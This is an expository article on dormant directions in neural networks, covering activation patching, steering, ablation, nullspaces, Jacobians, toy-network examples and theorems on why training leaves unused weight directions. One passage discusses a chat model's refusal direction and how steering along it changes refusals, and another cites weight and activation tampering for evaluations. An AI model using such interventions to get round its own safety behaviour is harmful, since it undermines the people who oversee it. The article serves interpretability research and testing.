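# Dormant directions in neural networks: normally inactive, yet able to change the output

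## Background: activations, directions and interventions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. These intermediate lists make up the network's internal state, and the network can compute an output from many more internal states than its ordinary inputs ever produce. A dormant direction is one along which the internal state hardly varies on ordinary inputs, although pushing the state along it changes the output strongly. Such a push can produce internal states that ordinary inputs don't. Researchers study dormant directions in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

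Dormant directions matter in practice because of how networks are tested. A tester feeds the network inputs and checks the outputs, which exercises only the internal states those inputs produce. The tester learns little about the other states, even if the results are good.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapted to neural networks a measure from software engineering called code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons (the individual numbers it computes between input and output) that exceed a threshold on at least one test input. With the threshold at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten random inputs ran every line of code in each network tested but activated at most 34% of the neurons. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%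 of the neurons in three different networks. However, the full test set for a detector of malicious PDF files activated 100%.

Even full neuron coverage would be only weak evidence that a network has no faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which higher coverage did not necessarily help testers find faults. An example from Pei and colleagues suggests one reason. In it, a network sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects redness. Ordinary pictures activate each neuron often enough, but red noses are rare, so a test can cover every neuron individually and still miss a fault that occurs only when both are active.

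Language models are especially hard to test because they have so many possible inputs. Each input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Che and colleagues propose supplementing such tests by altering the model's activations or weights directly.

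### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer or smaller component of the network computes for a given input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a component as anything inside the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation, from a single neuron to a whole layer. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space.

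A direction in this space is a vector v of length 1. An activation's value along v, also called its projection on v, is the dot product of the two, which is found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), the value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others.

Examining directions reveals gaps in testing that examining neurons one at a time misses. Suppose a layer of two neurons produces the activations (1, 1), (3, 3) and (6, 6) on three test inputs. Both neurons vary a good deal, but the value along the direction (0.71, −0.71) is 0 every time, so the tester hasn't seen what the network does when the two neurons differ.

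Another reason to work with directions is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a concept inside a network corresponds to a direction, or to a space spanned by a few directions, that need not line up with any one neuron. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite a range of empirical work supporting this hypothesis. The directions for different concepts can overlap, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons, but one neuron then responds to several unrelated things.

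A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a dictionary of more candidate directions than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights in that sum. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and caution that a direction from such a dictionary can be useful for prediction or control without being a variable that the original model uses.

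### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Modern language models are transformers, which keep one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which popularised this view, gives the stream's size as hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

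Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, while MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. In the notation of *Weight Patching* (2026), the attention step is

Z′ = Z + Attn(Norm(Z)),

where Z holds the stream at all positions and Norm rescales it. The MLP step then adds MLP(Norm(Z′)) in the same manner. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they determine the probabilities of the next token.

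Apart from the rescaling, layers take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate those matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream has no privileged set of axes. An arbitrary direction is therefore as good a candidate for a meaningful quantity as any coordinate.

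An MLP layer first multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. This gives the hidden activation, a vector that typically has four times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. The layer then multiplies the hidden activation by the down-projection matrix, W_out, which returns it to the size of the stream so it can be added to the stream. The hidden activation affects the rest of the network only through this multiplication, so W_out alone determines which changes to the hidden activation can have an effect beyond the layer.

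### Nullspace and rowspace

A small example makes the point. Let W_out have two rows and three columns, so that it turns three hidden neurons into a two-dimensional output:

```
W_out = | 1  0  1 |
        | 0  1  1 |
```

A hidden activation (a, b, c) gives the output (a + c, b + c), so (2, 1, 3) gives (5, 4). Adding 10 to each of the first two neurons and subtracting 10 from the third changes the activation to (12, 11, −7), but the output is still (5, 4). The output stays the same because the matrix sends (1, 1, −1) and all its multiples to zero. The vectors that a matrix sends to zero form its nullspace, which here is the line through (1, 1, −1) and the origin.

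The rowspace consists of all linear combinations of the matrix's rows, here the plane that contains (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It is perpendicular to the nullspace, and every vector splits in exactly one way into a part from each. For example, the change (3, 0, 0) is the sum of (1, 1, −1) in the nullspace and (2, −1, 1) in the rowspace. Because W_out maps the nullspace part to zero, multiplying W_out by the whole change or by the rowspace part alone gives the same result, (3, 0).

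In a real MLP, the nullspace of W_out is large. If the stream has 1,000 dimensions and the layer has 4,000 neurons, W_out has 1,000 rows, so its rowspace has at most 1,000 dimensions and its nullspace has at least 3,000. Activations can vary along the nullspace, and can even differ consistently between two kinds of input, without affecting the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues therefore split the direction of an intervention on an MLP's hidden activation into its nullspace and rowspace parts before they interpret its effect. A change along a rowspace direction always changes what the MLP adds to the stream, but its effect on the model's final output depends on the later layers.

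### Patching, steering and ablation

Observing activations shows which ones correlate with a behaviour, but not which ones cause it. To test for causes, researchers change an activation while the model runs and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling a landmark's location.

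Cirillo and colleagues carried out the same procedure on a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms, with 88% accuracy on its test set. The model correctly classified a recording of a vacuum cleaner and another of rain. They then ran it on the rain recording, but replaced the activation of the first block's MLP with the one from the vacuum cleaner recording. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching only the second block's MLP, or only the third's, had the same effect.

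Patching can also replace the activation's value along one direction and leave everything perpendicular to it alone. Write act_A and act_B for a component's activations on inputs A and B, and p_A and p_B for their values along v. Patching from A into B along v gives

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), act_A = (1, 8) and act_B = (2, 1). The values along v are p_A = 0.6 + 6.4 = 7 and p_B = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Patching adds the difference, 5, times v to act_B, which gives (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). The patched activation's value along v is 7, the same as on input A. Its value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1, the same as on input B, whereas on input A that value is −4. Each value occurs on a real input, but there may be no input that produces both.

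Steering adds a vector of the experimenter's choice to the activation h. In the simplest version, h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Steering (2, 1) along the same v with α = 5 gives (5, 5) again, by the same arithmetic as patching, but here the experimenter chooses the 5. A patch can only give the activation a value along v that some input has produced, while α can be as large as the experimenter likes. Steering vectors often come from differences between activations, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. For one set of experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers recorded the residual stream after a request to talk about some concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts.

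Ablation removes information. Cirillo and colleagues distinguish zero ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero, from mean ablation, which sets it to the average over a dataset. They also list patching, which replaces the activation with one from another input. To ablate a single direction, the experimenter subtracts the activation's value along it, so that h becomes h − (v·h)v. In the running example, (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose value along v is 0. If the values along v lie between 6 and 8 on every ordinary input, setting the value to 0 is a large and unusual change, and the mean is the safer replacement.

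*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes these interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour on a specified distribution of inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that ablating a variable that normally contributes to a behaviour may not change that behaviour, because another route through the network carries the same signal. They accept a change in output as evidence about the intervention, but require more evidence before treating it as an explanation of how the unmodified model works.

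### Gradients, Jacobians and singular vectors

Testing every possible push is impractical, but calculus can estimate the effects of small ones. Let M be a single number that measures the output, such as the difference between two logits. The gradient of M with respect to an activation is a vector that lists how fast M changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. It points in the direction in which M rises fastest per unit of length.

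The dot product of the gradient and the change in the activation also gives a quick estimate of what a patch would do. If the gradient at (2, 1) is (2, 0.5), the patch to (5, 5) changes the activation by (3, 4) and should raise M by about 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. Cirillo and colleagues describe this method, called attribution patching. It covers all the components at once with two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients), whereas actual patching needs a separate run for each component.

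The gradient gives a good estimate of a push's effect only near the starting point. Many networks use a nonlinear function called the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the input to a ReLU is −3, the gradient through it is zero and a small push has no effect. A push of 5 raises the input to 2 and switches the neuron on, but this effect can't be predicted from the gradient at −3.

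A Jacobian J extends the gradient from one output number to a whole later activation. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the later activation changes with coordinate j of the earlier one. A small push δ at the earlier layer shifts the later layer by approximately Jδ. If J has rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6), a push of length 0.1 along v = (0.6, 0.8) moves the later activation by 0.5, while a push of the same length along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) moves it by only 0.1.

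Those two directions are the Jacobian's right singular vectors, and the factors 5 and 1 are its singular values. Every Jacobian has such a set of mutually perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the layers in between stretch a small push along it. The top singular vector has the largest singular value, so a small push along it moves the later activation at least as far as any other push of the same length. A push along a direction with singular value zero has no effect to first order. For a plain matrix such as W_out, which is its own Jacobian, the directions with singular value zero span the nullspace.

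Unlike W_out, the Jacobian between two layers of a transformer changes with the input, so the top singular vector on one prompt may not be the top one on another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes Jacobians from intermediate layers to the final one and averages them over token positions and 1,000 prompts, to separate a model's general dispositions from what is specific to a single text. The choice of what to measure also matters, because a push that moves the final residual stream a long way may barely change the logits if the last rescaling and the unembedding shrink that shift.

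## What makes a direction dormant

A Jacobian's singular values measure only sensitivity to small changes in the activation, but dormancy also depends on how the activation varies on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues include this variation in their definition of dormancy, which covers subspaces as well as single directions.

### The formal definition

Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let D be a distribution of inputs. Pick a component of the model and a subspace U of its activation space. For any input y, let u_y be the projection of the component's activation onto U. Let M(x; U ← u) be the model's output on x when the experimenter replaces u_x with u.

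The subspace U is causally disconnected if

M(x; U ← u) = M(x) for every u in U.

It is dormant if it meets two conditions:

1. M(x; U ← u_y) ≈ M(x) with high probability over x and y from D.
2. For some u, M(x; U ← u) differs substantially from M(x).

Patching in values that occur on D therefore leaves the output almost unchanged whether the subspace is dormant or disconnected. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to try values that ordinary inputs don't produce.

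Makelov and colleagues describe their treatment as only somewhat formal. Anyone who applies it must decide how close the outputs have to be in condition 1, how high the probability has to be, and how large a difference counts as substantial in condition 2. They must also decide whether u has to change the output on most inputs or only on one.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a tiny network. It multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden activation (x, 0, x), then takes the dot product of this activation with the weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. An input of x = 1 gives the hidden activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, and x′ = 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and 5.

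The hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have different roles:

- h₁ varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is 0, so no value of h₁ affects the output. It is disconnected.
- h₂ is 0 on every input, so patching it replaces 0 with 0. Setting it to 3 would raise the output by 6. It is dormant.
- h₃ carries the signal. Patching it from x′ = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5.

We now patch from x′ into x along the normalised sum of the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The activation's value along v is 5/√2 for x′ and 1/√2 for x. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden activation becomes (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

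Patching h₃ gives the same output, so someone looking only at outputs could conclude that the network sends its signal along v. But patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and patching h₂ alone gives (1, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1 both times. The difference that the patch along v copies comes entirely from h₁, where it had no effect on the output. The patch works because it spreads that difference equally over h₁ and h₂, and h₂ does affect the output.

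The patch has the largest effect when its direction mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally. Along the direction (cos α, sin α, 0), the patch changes h₂ by 4 cos α sin α, which reaches its maximum of 2 at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture is also the most effective for any disconnected direction and any perpendicular dormant direction along which the activation's value never changes. They also use this mechanism to explain some patching results in the language model GPT-2, but Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that explanation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

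### Activity and potency

The effect of a patch is, to a first approximation, a product of two factors, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show. Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, taken halfway between them. Patching along a unit vector v changes the output by about

(w · v)(v · Δ).

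v · Δ is the direction's activity, or how much the value along v differs between the two inputs. w · v is its potency, or how fast the output changes as the activation moves along v. The toy network is linear, so the formula is exact there. With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), the direction along the sum of h₁ and h₂ has potency √2 and activity 2√2, and their product is the change of 4 found above.

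Either factor can be zero without the other, so there are four combinations. The toy network contains all four because the direction (−2, −1, 2)/3 is perpendicular to both sets of weights.

| Direction | Values for x = 1 and x′ = 5 | Output change per unit of push | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), or h₃ | 1 and 5 | 1 | active and potent |
| (1, 0, 0), or h₁ | 1 and 5 | 0 | active and disconnected |
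| (0, 1, 0), or h₂ | 0 and 0 | 2 | inactive and potent (dormant) |
| (−2, −1, 2)/3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | inactive and disconnected |

Patching has no effect in the last three rows. Recording activations shows that h₁ is active, but to distinguish h₂ from the direction in the bottom row, the experimenter has to push the activations along each direction and see whether the output changes. Recordings can also make an activation look more influential than it is. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-2 XL in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on the model's predictions.

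Neuroscientists had already distinguished between potent and disconnected patterns of activity. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) asked how a monkey's motor cortex can be active well before a movement without moving the muscles. They found that, while the monkey held still and prepared to move, the changes in activity cancelled out in the combined signal to the muscles. They called such patterns output-null, and the patterns that do reach the muscles output-potent. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, neural activity moved a cursor through two output-potent dimensions, while eight output-null dimensions had no effect on it.

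According to the review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), output-null activity doesn't drive movement directly but is essential to the computation as a whole. Brain circuits feed back into themselves, so activity that has no effect on the muscles now can shape the activity that moves them later. An output-potent pattern isn't necessarily dormant, since it may be in constant use. It would count as dormant only if the data were limited to the moments when the monkey is preparing to move, and as active once the data included movement.

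### What the classification depends on

**The input distribution.** In artificial networks too, whether a direction is dormant depends on the inputs considered. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a behavioural null-space for a function ψ, such as all the layers after a certain point, and a set X of activations. This space contains every vector v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X. Adding activations to X can shrink this space but never enlarge it, so a vector that has no effect on one set of inputs may change the output for some inputs in a larger set.

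A small push can fail to reveal a dormant direction, as an example from Grant and colleagues shows. Their small network adds up the outputs of three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive, and otherwise to class B. On the four natural inputs, the third ReLU receives 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it always outputs 0. For the class B input where it receives −1, raising that value by 0.9 changes nothing, but raising it by 1.5 makes the unit output 0.5 and changes the class to A. Grant and colleagues produce exactly this activation by steering with the difference between the two classes' average activations.

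The value that enters the third ReLU is dormant under the formal definition even though it varies from −2 to 0 on natural inputs. The ReLU returns 0 for all of these values. The "inactive and potent" row of the table therefore covers only the simplest kind of dormant direction. A direction can also be dormant because its natural values vary only within a range that doesn't affect the output.

The effect of a push can also depend on the rest of the activation. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and an extra context value. The intervention that turned B into A still produces A when the context value is below 0.75, but produces C when it is above 0.75. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 produces C. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

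A dormant subspace can contain directions that are not dormant, and patching the whole subspace doesn't reveal them. In the toy network, the plane spanned by h₁ and h₂ is dormant because patching both units from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, while setting h₂ to 3 changes the output. Patching only along the direction v, which lies in this plane, changes the output from 1 to 5.

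A branch of probability theory has a similar notion. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) calls a causal effect "dormant" when a cause has an effect but no active one. In an example from *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), setting the first of three variables to 0 does not by itself affect the third. Setting only the second to 0 makes the third 0 with probability 1/4, but setting both to 0 lowers this probability to 1/8. If the model leaves out the second variable, the first has no causal effect at all, so here too, whether an effect counts as dormant depends on which parts of the system the analysis includes.

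**The basis.** Makelov and colleagues also describe the toy network with rotated axes:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

Along these axes, the hidden activation (x, 0, x) has the values 0.71x, −1.22x and 0, and the outgoing weights are 1.41, 0 and 1.73. The network still returns x, but now d₁ carries the signal, d₂ is disconnected and d₃ is dormant. The axis d₁ is the same vector as v, which looked like a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction before the rotation. The direction h₃, which carried the signal before, is now a mixture of d₂ and d₃.

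Rotating the axes doesn't change the class of any vector. The vector that was h₂ still has the value 0 on every input, and a unit push along it still changes the output by 2. But rotation changes the account of how the network works, including whether a patch along v follows the network's own signal or activates a dormant direction. Stretching an axis changes the measurements. If the network stored h₂ at a tenth of its scale and read it with a weight of 20, it would compute the same function, but a unit push would change the output by 20.

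Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their toy network. They argue that in a real model, a rotation that swapped the roles would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They expect explanations that respect the boundaries between components to be simpler, because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. This is a reason to prefer some bases, but it doesn't prove that they are correct.

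### Why potency needs a baseline

Condition 2 of the definition is met if some value along the direction changes the output substantially, however extreme that value is. In the toy network, every direction that isn't disconnected meets this condition, because a long enough push can change the output by any amount. Calling a direction potent is therefore informative only if the length of the push is stated and pushes of the same length in most other directions change the output less.

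Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for how the effect grows in a language model. They measure the change in the model's output probabilities by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a push of length α along a unit vector v, it is approximately

(α²/2) vᵀGv,

where G is a matrix that combines the Jacobian from the activation to the logits with the current output probabilities. A push ten times as long therefore has about a hundred times the effect, as long as the approximation holds. Predictions from this formula closely matched the measured changes for 64 random directions and lengths from 0.3 to 128. Comparing a long push along one direction with a short push along another would mostly compare their lengths.

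The baseline is the effect of pushing in random directions by the same length. In the toy network, a push of length 1 in a random direction changes the output by about 1.3 (the root mean square over all directions). The same push along the dormant unit h₂ changes it by 2, more than a typical random direction does. Along h₃ the change is only 1, less than for a typical random direction, even though h₃ carries the whole signal. The largest possible change, about 2.2, comes from pushing along (0, 2, 1).

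The contrast can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose the output depended on a single direction out of 1,000. A random unit vector would typically overlap with that direction by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so a random push would need to be about 32 times as long as a push along that direction to have the same effect. Shafran and Geva therefore scaled the directions they found for various concepts to length 1 and compared them with 16 random ones. Since G changes with the prompt, both sets of directions have to be tested on the same prompts.

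### Hard cases

Suppose a direction has the value 0 except on the one input in a million that mentions a particular village, where it improves the output. Two inputs drawn at random differ in this feature about twice in a million pairs, so patching almost always leaves the output unchanged. The direction therefore counts as dormant on D, even though it is reachable and is active on a distribution of texts about the village. The definition groups rarely used directions with directions that no input ever uses, and sampling would seldom distinguish them. A sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including a mention of the village, and a tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance.

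Suppose a chat model trained to decline harmful requests does so through a refusal direction, whose value is high on harmful requests and low on all others, and that pushing the activation along this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests too. The direction is dormant on a distribution of harmless requests, but clearly active on an even mixture of harmful and harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, about 2% of random pairs contain one harmful and one harmless request, so the direction counts as dormant if "high probability" means 95% but not if it means 99%. Calling the direction dormant without naming the distribution and the threshold would be misleading, since the model relies on it for one of its intended behaviours.

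**A direction with a large activation is dormant if the activation never varies.** If h₂ is 3 on every input and the toy network subtracts 6 from its output to compensate, the network still returns x. Every patch replaces 3 with 3, so h₂ is still dormant, even though setting it to 0 would lower the output by 6. Makelov and colleagues' proof about equal shares covers this case because it requires the value along the dormant direction to be constant, but not necessarily zero. This seems the right choice, because subtracting a constant later in the network can cancel any constant value, which makes the zero point arbitrary.

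In the toy network, the disconnected direction h₁ and the dormant direction h₂ span the same plane as their normalised sum, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and their normalised difference, (1, −1, 0)/√2. Neither the sum nor the difference is dormant, because the activation varies along both. The sum contributes x to the output and the difference contributes −x, so their effects cancel. With h₃ included, the network computes x − x + x, as Wu and colleagues point out. Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 raises the output by 4 along the sum and lowers it by 4 along the difference.

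No intervention on the toy network can decide between the two descriptions, because both fit the same weights. Wu and colleagues consider both legitimate. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that in such cases the negative contribution is not a separate mechanism. Patching along the sum moves the activation along h₂, which the input never changes, and patching along the difference contributes negatively only because it reverses that movement.

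Makelov and colleagues consider cancelling pairs the less likely explanation in real models. They doubt that strong signals with almost exactly opposite effects are common. They also argue that if cancelling pairs were the explanation, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain one, whereas studies of particular tasks have usually found that only a few components are involved. They concede that there is no settled definition of the true explanation, and that researchers have observed some whole components counteracting others.

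The choice is easier when the cancelling directions are individual neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and feed into the output with weights 1 and −1. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so these two axes are built into the network. Removing one neuron would also leave the other's effect on the output uncancelled. Each neuron is active and potent, while the direction along which their values differ is dormant.

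## Why training leaves dormant directions behind

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. A dormant direction has almost no effect on those errors, so training can leave it in place. The most developed explanation of where such directions come from has four steps:

1. The data occupy only some of the dimensions available to them.
2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights only along the occupied dimensions.
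3. The weights along the unused dimensions therefore keep their random starting values.
4. Those values are large enough that a moderate push along an unused dimension changes the output substantially.

### A linear example

One example is a model with two inputs and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every training input has the form (x₁, 0), the target is 2x₁, and the weights start at (0.1, 3). Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input, and the multiple depends on the error. The second coordinate of the input is always 0, so w₂ never changes and training ends at (2, 3).

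The model now makes no errors on its data. It correctly outputs 2 for (1, 0), but it outputs 5 for (1, 1). Adding 1 to the unused input raises the output by 3, which is more than adding 1 to the input that carries the signal does. The unused input is dormant, like the unit h₂ in the earlier toy network.

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, work through the same case for any number of unused inputs. Every choice of the unused weights fits the data equally well, and gradient descent leaves these weights at their initial values.

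Weight decay changes this because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and training pushes back up only those that affect the training error. If the shrinkage is 0.1% a step, 1,000 steps multiply w₂ by 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which reduces it from 3 to about 1.1. After 5,000 steps, w₂ is about 0.02, while w₁ stays close to 2.

The same reasoning applies to hidden layers. Gradient descent changes each row of a weight matrix by multiples of the activations the matrix receives during training, so it can't change how the matrix responds to a direction perpendicular to all of them. However, these activations shift as the earlier layers learn, so the weights along a hidden direction keep their starting values only if that direction stays unused throughout training.

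### Theorems for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the argument for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

N(x) = u₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + uₘReLU(wₘ·x).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each wᵢ is now a whole vector of input weights, whose coordinates start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are 1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training leaves them fixed. All the training data lie in a linear subspace P. For any point x₀ in P, the part of the gradient of N that is perpendicular to P has a length of at least

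√(kℓ / 2md),

where

- d is the number of input dimensions,
- ℓ is the number of those dimensions that the data leave unused,
- m is the number of hidden neurons,
- k is the number of hidden neurons that are active on x₀.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused, the bound is √(0.5 × 0.9 / 2), or about 0.47. With 1,000 input dimensions, it fails with probability less than one in 10²⁴.

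Suppose that each of the 1,000 coordinates of x₀ is about 1 in size, so that x₀ has a length of about 32, and that the output is 1. If the slope stayed at 0.47, a push of length 2.1, about 7% of the length of the input, would bring the output down to 0, and a slightly longer push would change the predicted class. Melamed and colleagues caution that a large gradient doesn't guarantee that such a push exists, since neurons can switch on or off along the way.

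The proof begins by rotating the space so that the data are zero in the last ℓ of the d coordinates. This is allowed because the random starting weights have no preferred orientation. As in the linear example, training then leaves the last ℓ coordinates of every wᵢ at their starting values. These coordinates don't affect which neurons are active on x₀, because x₀ is also zero there. The gradient perpendicular to P is therefore a sum of k independent random vectors, and its squared length averages kℓ/md. By a standard bound on Gaussian vectors, the squared length is seldom less than half this average, which gives the 2 in the formula.

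#### One push for every input

A second theorem does establish that a push can change the prediction, and the same direction works for every input in P. The direction is built from the unused parts of the weight vectors: add up those of the neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of the neurons with positive ones. In high dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular. A push along this sum therefore raises the input to each neuron with a negative output weight and lowers it for each neuron with a positive one, so the output falls. Pushing the opposite way raises the output. Only the length of the push depends on the input, and it is at most

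8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the other class.

This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With 1,000 input dimensions, 900 of them unused, it covers only networks with at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments found similar behaviour in wider networks. In one experiment, they trained both layers of a 100-neuron network on seven points along a line in the plane. The boundary between the two classes passed close to the points, on either side of the line, so a small step off the line changed the prediction. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

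#### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation

If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient perpendicular to P is, with high probability, at most β√(2kℓ/m). The standard choice, β = 1/√d, gives an upper bound of 0.95 in the example above, so the true value lies between 0.47 and 0.95. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) lowers the upper bound to at most 1/√d, or about 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions.

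L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as weight decay. It multiplies the upper bound by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ, where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the penalty and T is the number of steps. If the penalty shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, 1,000 steps lower the bound from 0.95 to 0.35, and about 3,800 steps lower it as much as the smaller starting weights do.

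Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller starting weights on MNIST digits that they had projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They trained three-layer networks after dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors, then measured how far they had to push 200 random images to change the prediction. Smaller starting weights increased the distance needed in directions outside the subspace, but had almost no effect on the distance needed within it. The theory predicts this result if the vulnerability outside the subspace comes from leftover starting weights.

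### Do real data leave dimensions unused?

Real data vary mostly along relatively few dimensions, but they don't lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 86 of the 784 dimensions of MNIST account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the figures are 98 and 216. The remaining 5% of the variance matters because gradient descent will change a weight if its input varies at all.

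He and colleagues show that this change can be extremely slow. Suppose x₂ in the linear example is now random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of exactly 0, while x₁ has a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes about 10% of the error in w₁ but only 0.001% of w₂. After 1,000 steps, w₁ has settled at 2, while w₂ is still about 2.97. Halving w₂ would take about 69,000 steps. In general, the time is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Meanwhile, x₂ is dormant in the approximate sense of the definition, because its natural variation moves the output by about 0.03, while adding 1 to x₂ moves it by about 3.

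Training for longer may not help either. If the target isn't exactly linear, some of the model's remaining error correlates with the noise by chance. Because the noise is so small, fitting that correlation takes a large weight. He and colleagues prove that the final weight is at most of order 1/(σ√N) for N training examples. With σ = 0.01, it takes about 10,000 examples to bring this bound down to the order of 1.

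A direction can also stay dormant while the weights change if its input is constant but not zero. Suppose x₂ is always 1, and the model also adds a bias b, which starts at 0, to every output. Fitting the data requires only that w₂ + b = 0. Gradient descent changes w₂ and b by the same amount at each step, so they end at 1.5 and −1.5. Adding 1 to x₂ still raises the output by 1.5.

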